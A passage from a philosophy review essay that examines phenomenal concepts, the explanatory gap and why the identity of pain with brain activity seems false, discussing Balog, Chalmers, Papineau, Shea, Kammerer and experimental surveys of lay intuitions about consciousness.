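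Balog defends a view of this kind. She accepts that people are acquainted with their experiences, that is, they know them directly and not through an intermediate appearance. She bases this on the constitutional account, on which an experience is part of the thought about it. Goff quotes her as saying that we have a "direct, unmediated, substantial insight" into the nature of our experiences, but that this insight reveals nothing about their "metaphysical nature". On her view, a person can therefore be acquainted with a brain state without learning that it is one.

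Goff objects that Balog's account offers acquaintance in name only. The British empiricists thought the mind was so close to its own ideas that it could see what they were. Balog keeps this closeness, but on her view it doesn't show people what their experiences are. If the concept of pain reveals nothing about what pain consists of, it is as opaque as the concept "that stuff", even though a pain is part of it.

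Goff questions whether people could be acquainted with only part of an experience's nature. If someone in agony is in contact with only one aspect of the agony, it is unclear how they can be certain that they are in agony, and not just that this aspect is present. If they are in contact with all of it, it is unclear why they would know only part of its nature.

The second option is more defensible than Goff allows. Someone with no musical training can hear a whole chord without being able to say which notes are in it. The comparison is imperfect, because a listener can learn to pick out the notes with practice, but nobody can learn to pick out neurons in a headache. A physicalist can attribute this difference to the way human introspection works. Yetter-Chappell's Mary*, whose brain matches its own states with descriptions of them, would not have that limitation.

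The remaining dispute is over the word "insight". Balog can say that Mary, on seeing red, comes to know the experience by having it, without learning what it consists of. These kinds of knowledge are clearly different in the case of a colour on a wall, because someone can know the colour by how it looks and have no idea how paint reflects light. But the colour's look is distinct from the way the paint reflects light, and there seems to be no such distinction between a pain and how it feels. Balog's position is coherent, but it requires people to give up the natural thought that they learn what pain is by feeling it.

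### Dualist theories of phenomenal concepts

Both physicalists and dualists use phenomenal concepts. Papineau calls them "common coin" among nearly all philosophers who work on consciousness. Chalmers gives a detailed theory of them in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*. On his account, a person who attends to the quality of an experience can make that quality part of a concept, which then picks out the same quality in every situation the person considers.

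Chalmers illustrates this with Inverted Mary, a physical duplicate of Mary whose experiences of red and green are swapped. Both leave their rooms, look at a tomato and think, "Tomatoes cause experiences like this." Each woman's belief rules out the possibility that tomatoes cause the experience the other is having. So their beliefs differ, although their brains are exactly alike.

The case differs from Twin Earth, where neither twin's belief that there is water in the glass rules out the liquid's being H2O or XYZ. To rule one out, the twins would have to learn some chemistry, and they would no longer be duplicates once they had learned different chemistry. Chalmers says "very loosely" that the referent of a phenomenal concept is present inside its sense, where Frege placed only a mode of presentation.

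Chalmers developed this theory without assuming dualism. A posteriori physicalists can accept it and add that Inverted Mary, like a zombie, is conceivable but impossible.

Fürst (2014), in *A Dualist Account of Phenomenal Concepts*, first argues against Papineau's claim that a phenomenal concept would refer to the same experience even if it came with a different feeling. Suppose Mary's concept of how blue looks came with an experience of orange. If she used it to work out whether blue looks like a mixture of two other colours, she might well decide that it does. Fürst concludes that the concept has to contain the experience it is about. On her "encapsulation" account, that experience also represents itself, which lets Mary use her concepts to compare shades of blue.

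So far this resembles Block's view, but Fürst thinks it leads to dualism:

1. Experiences seem subjective, because people have them from a first-person point of view.
2. Whatever seems subjective seems non-physical.
3. An experience that represents itself can have hidden properties, but none that contradict the way it represents itself.
4. So experiences are not physical.

Step 2 is doubtful because a state that a person knows from the inside need not seem non-physical, unless the person already believes that physical states can be known only from the outside. Step 3 is false of representations in general, since the sentence "This sentence contains ten words" represents itself incorrectly. Fürst could reply that an experience represents itself by displaying properties it has, as a decorator's card does, and that a card can't display a colour it lacks. But a card that displays scarlet doesn't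 display what it is or isn't made of, and a pain could display how it feels without displaying that the feeling is not physical.

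## Why does the identity seem false even to people who accept it?

Many philosophers think that pain is a brain process but still can't help feeling that the two are different. Papineau thinks the explanatory gap comes from this feeling, not from anything the identity leaves unexplained. On his view, physicalists never fully believe the identity. At some level they go on thinking of pain as an extra product of the brain, so they want to know why the brain produces it.

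Papineau's example of "today is Tuesday" suggests that an identity can resist derivation without seeming mysterious. If he is right, the more usual explanation, that we can't derive truths about pain from physical truths, isn't enough to explain why this particular identity is so hard to believe.

### Do physicalists believe their own theory?

Papineau sees signs of disbelief in the way physicalists talk. They often say that the brain "generates" consciousness or "gives rise to" it, as if the two were different things. Fire gives rise to smoke, but nobody says that H2O gives rise to water. *The Derivability Gap* makes a similar observation about materialists' language but attributes the difficulty to the failure of derivation, so the way physicalists talk does not settle which diagnosis is correct.

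Papineau also compares zombies with the case of Cicero, the Roman orator whom English writers used to call Tully. Anyone who knows that Cicero was Tully finds it absurd that Cicero might have existed without Tully. A physicalist should find it just as absurd that C-fibres might fire without pain, yet at first zombies seem possible to almost everyone, including physicalists.

One could make sense of Cicero without Tully by taking the names to mean "the greatest Roman orator" and "the greatest Roman statesman". Papineau answers that this makes the contrast with zombies even stranger. "Pain" has no such descriptive meaning, so zombies should be harder to make sense of than Cicero without Tully, yet they are easier.

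The contrast is real, but it may have a cause other than disbelief. Few physicalists are as sure of their theory as they are that Cicero was Tully, and someone who is 90% sure of an identity has reason to take the alternative seriously. People can also be sure of something without seeing why it could not be otherwise. Someone who looks up the thousandth decimal digit of pi can be certain that it is 9 and still feel that it might just as well have been 4, because they haven't worked it out themselves. This example fits the usual diagnosis better than Papineau's.

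Papineau's diagnosis is also hard to test. It implies that anyone who fully believed the identity would feel no gap. But if a physicalist reports feeling one, Papineau can say that this person doesn't fully believe the identity. A fair test would need a way to measure belief that doesn't depend on whether the person feels a gap.

### Culture and two ways of thinking

People may find dualism natural simply because they grew up with it. Papineau notes that Christian theology relies on it and that mainstream science supported it until fairly recently. The philosopher Richard Rorty thought that a community raised on materialism would find nothing puzzling about the mind and the brain. On this account, the intuition should fade as the culture changes, which Papineau doubts.

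Dualist ideas also appear outside the modern West. *Mind-body dualism as social signalling* describes a thought experiment by the Persian philosopher Ibn Sina, who lived about 600 years before Descartes. A man comes into existence floating in darkness, with no sensations and no control over a body. Ibn Sina held that the man would still be conscious, and inferred that the soul is immaterial. But Ibn Sina belonged to a religious tradition that believed in souls, so his example doesn't rule out a cultural cause for dualist ideas.

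The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks infants develop dualism without being taught. According to Bloom, people have one mental system for understanding other minds and another for predicting how physical objects behave. Each event engages only one of them, so minds and bodies seem to be different kinds of things. This would explain why people so easily follow stories in which two characters swap bodies.

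Papineau objects that Bloom's account predicts too much. The system for understanding minds also deals with beliefs, including those that don't feel like anything, such as your belief that Jack stole the tarts when you aren't thinking about it. Papineau says nobody feels that such a belief must be non-physical, so the intuition seems to concern feelings, not minds in general.

### Reviving the feeling

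Papineau has long favoured a different cause, which he calls the antipathetic fallacy. He applies it to claims such as that the experience of seeing red is activity in V4, an area of the visual cortex. People often have or imagine the experience while thinking about it, but thinking about V4 doesn't bring any redness to mind. The description of the brain therefore seems to leave the experience out, and people conclude that it must be about something else. This is a mistake, because a thought can be about an experience without reproducing it, just as the word "pain" can refer to pain without causing any.

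If this is the cause, the intuition should appear whenever one side of an identity revives a feeling and the other does not. Pär Sundström offered a counterexample: "the experience of seeing red is John's most salient current experience". The first description may revive the experience while the second may not, but nobody finds the identity hard to believe. Papineau replies that people may also imagine red when they think about John's experience, or may not imagine it in either case. He has no evidence for either suggestion and says experiments would help.

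In *Using Phenomenal Concepts to Explain Away The Intuition of Contingency*, Shea argues that existing psychological evidence counts against the proposal. Ordinary concepts often come with sensory imagery. For example, cueing people to think about a particular sense affects how quickly and accurately they can say whether leaves rustle. Brain areas involved in perception are also active during tasks that seem to require only abstract knowledge. People can also think about an experience without reviving it, as the patient leaving the dentist does. Shea concludes that there is no general difference in feeling between the two kinds of thought.

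This doesn't completely refute Papineau, because the rustle that may come to mind when someone thinks about leaves is not itself a leaf. Only a thought about an experience can contain what it is about, so this is the only case in which someone could mistake the absence of a feeling for the absence of a reference to it. The more serious difficulty for him is that the identity seems just as doubtful to people who are thinking about pain without feeling or imagining any.

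When people learn that Cicero is Tully, they normally combine what they know about each into a single mental file. Andrew Melnyk suggests that they can't do this for pain and C-fibre firing because the two files are in different parts of the brain. His explanation doesn't depend on reviving a feeling. As Papineau points out, the same should then be true of redness and the way a surface reflects light, since people also think about colours with the sensory parts of the brain. Melnyk accepts this and says that people do resist identifying redness with a way of reflecting light, but that they don't count this resistance as a separate puzzle because they attribute it to the experience of red. That is possible, but it makes his prediction difficult to check.

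### Following a feeling into the brain

Shea's own explanation starts from how people learn about ordinary things. You hear an animal miaow, keep your eye on it, stroke it and find that it purrs. Because you have followed one animal throughout, you learn that things that miaow also purr. You can tell when you have a pain, but you can't follow it into your head and watch what else it does. Shea thinks this practical obstacle keeps the concept of pain apart from scientific concepts and deprives people of the kind of evidence that usually persuades them of an identity.

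Shea draws a comparison with the geneticist William Bateson, who in 1916 called it "inconceivable" that particles of chromatin, the material of chromosomes, could have the powers of genes. Bateson disliked microscopy and had no close colleague skilled in it. Shea suggests that this is partly why Bateson could not see how his knowledge of chromosomes and his knowledge of heredity could be about the same thing.

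Shea's account, unlike many accounts of phenomenal concepts, is not very vulnerable to Chalmers's master argument, because the obstacle it describes is physical and a zombie would face it too. But Chalmers's reply to Balog's Yogis is a problem for Shea. A Yogi who recognises a brain state that has no feel can't trace it into the brain either, yet it seems the Yogi would easily believe a scientist who said which state it was.

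Shea proposes an experiment in which one group of volunteers would watch their own brain activity while having various experiences, or receive magnetic pulses to the brain that make them see flashes. A matched group would learn as much about the brain, but only from the outside, like Mary in her room. Shea predicts that the first group would lose more of the intuition that the identity is false. He says neuroscientists tend not to feel this intuition strongly, but he treats this as anecdotal, since people who never felt it may be more likely to become neuroscientists.

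If the experiment succeeded, it would show that the intuition depends partly on unfamiliarity, but not that the volunteers had learned why the brain activity feels as it does, because dualists also expect flashes to accompany the pulses. The story of Bateson has the same limitation. Doubts like his disappeared once biologists could explain how chromosomes carry hereditary traits, and Levine complains that nobody has a comparable explanation of pain.

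### Simple sensations

The accounts from Papineau, Melnyk and Shea all concern how people think about experiences. *The sensory basis of the epistemic gap* (2016) instead proposes that the identity seems false because some sensory representations have no internal structure, and that the odd features of phenomenal concepts are only effects of this. Fazekas and Jakab, in *Sensory Representation and Cognitive Architecture*, similarly argue that phenomenal concepts are no different from other concepts.

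A trained musician may be able to pick out the notes of a piano chord, but not the overtones that make a cello sound like a cello. The brain processes the overtones, but the rest of the mind receives only the resulting sound. If the look of red reaches thought in the same way, people will find nothing in it to analyse. They will also find it easy to imagine red and green swapped, since neither look contains anything that ties it to a particular role.

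The proposal predicts that the intuition is strongest for simple qualities and weaker for experiences that people can break into parts. This fits philosophers' frequent use of red and pain as examples. But hearing a chord doesn't seem any more physical to a musician who can name its notes. Defenders of the proposal can say that each note is itself a simple quality. Even so, the lack of structure better explains why people can't describe red than why they think red is not in the brain. A person who can't analyse a quality could have no opinion about what it is.

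### Experiences as ultimate seemings

Kammerer, in *Conscious Experiences as Ultimate Seemings*, objects that most versions of the phenomenal concept strategy treat phenomenal concepts as an exceptional kind of concept. He proposes instead that people treat experiences as ultimate seemings. For example, a straight stick looks bent when half of it is under water, so it looks different from how it is. But people don't normally suppose that the look itself could be different from how it seems. Anyone who thinks of pain this way will reject the suggestion that it seems like an ache but is really a pattern of neurons.

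This would explain why the intuition arises for feelings but not for unfelt beliefs, and why learning more neuroscience does so little to remove it. This explanation is close to the idea that having an experience reveals its nature, but here that idea is a habit of thought that may be mistaken.

Kammerer has since defended illusionism, which *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism* describes as the view that conscious experience does not exist and only seems to. The account of ultimate seemings does not require illusionism. A physicalist can hold that experiences are real but that people wrongly believe they are exactly as they seem, much as people once believed that whales were fish. An illusionist can argue that being exactly as it seems is part of what "experience" means, and that nothing in the brain is like that, so there are no experiences.

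Chalmers objects that illusionism is false because people obviously have experiences. In a passage quoted in Closer To Truth's *Kammerer's Introspective Illusionism*, Kammerer answers that nobody can defend this premise, in the sense the objection needs, without assuming illusionism is false. If people do treat experiences as ultimate seemings, we should expect them to find illusionism absurd whether or not it is true, because "your pain only seems to exist" sounds like a contradiction to someone who thinks a pain just is a way of seeming. This weakens Chalmers's appeal to what is obvious, but it gives no reason to think that nobody is ever in pain.

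### Do most people have the intuition?

All these explanations assume that the intuition is widespread. In *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, Díaz tested this assumption with four online surveys. In three of them, participants rated two claims from 1 to 6: that activity in a certain brain region fully explains the properties of pain, and that the feeling of pain is just that activity. The table shows the share who rated each claim above 3.

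| Participants | What they read first | Activity fully explains pain | Pain is just the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | Findings that link pain to the region | 81% | 79% |
| 64 | All of those findings, some of them or none | 81% | 77% |
| 60 | A text that calls pain subjective and the identity controversial | 47% | 57% |

Participants in the first two surveys also rated matching claims about water and H2O. In the first, their ratings for pain and water did not differ significantly. In the second, they agreed somewhat more with the claims about water.

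In the fourth survey, 119 people rated statements for and against an explanatory gap on a scale from 1 to 7. On the combined measure, 41% leaned towards a gap, 48% leaned against one and the rest were at the midpoint. Those who thought the science in the text was good or complete were less likely to see a gap. Scores on a test of reflective thinking and a questionnaire about attention to one's feelings did not predict the answers. Díaz concludes that people who see a gap are reacting to the state of the science and not to consciousness.

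That conclusion is too strong, because people who already reject the identity may think poorly of research that seems to support it. Díaz tried to rule this out using the questionnaire, but its items, such as "Being in touch with emotions is essential", are a weak measure of how well someone knows what pain is like. The percentages are more informative, since they show that many people will readily agree that pain is brain activity and that the wording matters a great deal. But Papineau expects people to accept the identity in theory and resist it intuitively, and a survey that asks whether they agree may measure only what they accept in theory.

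Zombies might provide a better test. Fischer and Sytsma (2021), in *Zombie Intuitions*, suspected that the word "zombie" makes people think of the unconscious creatures in films even when the context rules this out. In their main study, they called the same being a "zombie" for some participants and a "duplicate" for others. They found that the word affected people's answers, and that only a small minority found the being conceivable when it was called a "duplicate".

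Chalmers (2022), in *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)*, replies that earlier philosophers made the same argument using terms such as "absent qualia" and "imitation man", and that it seemed no less effective. This is a reasonable defence of the argument's effect on philosophers, but it doesn't address the separate finding, listed by Liu (2022) in *All is Dark Inside*, that most participants did not find the duplicate conceivable at first sight. If that result holds up, Papineau is wrong that zombies seem possible to nearly everybody. It would weaken Chalmers's own argument less, because that argument concerns what is conceivable after ideal reasoning, not first impressions.

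Other researchers question whether most people have the philosopher's concept of experience. Díaz describes a 2010 study by Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery in which most philosophers denied that a robot could see red or feel pain, while non-philosophers generally denied only that it could feel pain. In *No Problem* (2019), Sytsma and Ozdemir extend this work across cultures and argue that the concept is not widespread. Critics answer that people may have taken "seeing red" to mean detecting red, which a robot can do without feeling anything.

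In a newer survey, reported in *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025), participants generally thought of digestion as physical but gave mixed answers about consciousness. Those who believed more strongly in an immortal soul tended to give non-physicalist answers. The intuition therefore seems common but far from universal.

### Mary in the brain scanner

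*The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology* (Berent, 2023) reports five small online experiments on reactions to the story of Mary. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how "transformative" a new experience was and how likely it was to show up in a brain scan.

In one experiment, 57 participants read about either Mary, who sees a red rose for the first time, or Susan, a painter with a perfect feel for colour who takes a course in colour science. Participants thought that Mary's experience was transformative and would show up in her brain. On average, they did not think that Susan's new knowledge was transformative or would show up in hers. In another experiment, 29 participants compared Mary seeing the rose consciously with a flash too brief for her to notice. They rated the conscious experience as more transformative and more likely to show up in her brain. The more transformative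 they considered it, the more they expected it to show up in a brain scan (r = 0.51).

Berent argues that people's expectation of finding Mary's experience in her brain contradicts dualism's account of the intuition. If the experience struck them because it seemed non-physical, they should not expect to find it there. Berent (2024), in *Consciousness isn't "hard"*, adds that people treat consciousness as separate from the body when they think about zombies and as bodily when they think about Mary. Since consciousness doesn't change from one story to the other, she concludes that these intuitions reflect psychological biases and not what consciousness is.

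But the two reactions are consistent, because a property dualist expects every experience to come with a change in the brain, and so expects Mary's first sight of red to show up in a scan. Participants were not asked whether the experience is the brain activity or only accompanies it. Berent acknowledges that her predictions for dualism rest on assumptions that go beyond Chalmers's own claims.

In an experiment with 56 participants, Berent also asked which traits would appear in an exact replica of a person's body and which would survive death. Participants thought that traits involving knowledge and belief were less likely than other psychological traits to appear in the replica, and more likely to survive death. This counts against Papineau's reason for rejecting Bloom's account, which was that people don't regard unfelt beliefs as non-physical. It also suggests that ordinary dualism differs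 from the intuition that troubles philosophers. The participants treated knowledge as the least bodily part of the mind, whereas philosophers usually find knowledge easier than feeling to explain physically.

### Does explaining the intuition discredit it?

Papineau argues that the intuition would be no evidence for dualism even if nobody could explain it:

1. An observation supports a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false.
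2. Beliefs affect what people say and do, so they belong to the physical world.
3. If physical events have complete physical causes, non-physical experiences do not cause beliefs.
4. So the physical causes that make people believe in dualism would make them believe in it whether or not it was true.
5. So the fact that people believe in dualism does not support it.

Interactionists reject the assumption in step 3 that physical causes are complete. A dualist who accepts Chalmers's theory of phenomenal concepts can reject step 2, because on that theory a belief about an experience may contain the experience and so be partly non-physical. Even then, people would say the same things about the gap if dualism were false, so what they say would not be evidence for dualism.

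The argument also has a consequence that Papineau doesn't discuss. If non-physical pains cause no beliefs, they don't cause people to believe that they are in pain, so by the same reasoning that belief would be no evidence of non-physical pains. Epiphenomenalists usually answer that people know about their pains by having them, not by noticing their own beliefs. They could say the same about the difference between pain and the brain, but only if having a pain reveals that it is not physical, which physicalists deny.

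A causal explanation discredits an intuition if the cause would have produced the intuition whether or not it was true. A stopped clock that reads three o'clock is no evidence that it is three, though it may be. Likewise, if the intuition comes from Shea's practical obstacle or Papineau's fallacy, people would have it in both a physical world and a dualist one, so it is no evidence of which one they live in. On Díaz's explanation, however, people doubt that pain is brain activity because the science is incomplete, which is a reason for doubt that more science could answer.

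Papineau expects the identity to keep seeming false even if everyone comes to accept physicalism, much as the ground still feels at rest to people who know that the earth is moving. Physics explains why we cannot feel this motion, but psychologists have not yet settled on a comparable explanation of why pain seems distinct from the brain. Even a complete explanation would answer only those who reject the identity because it seems false. Levine's question does not depend on that impression, since many physicalists who accept the identity agree that nobody can work out from the physical facts how pain feels.
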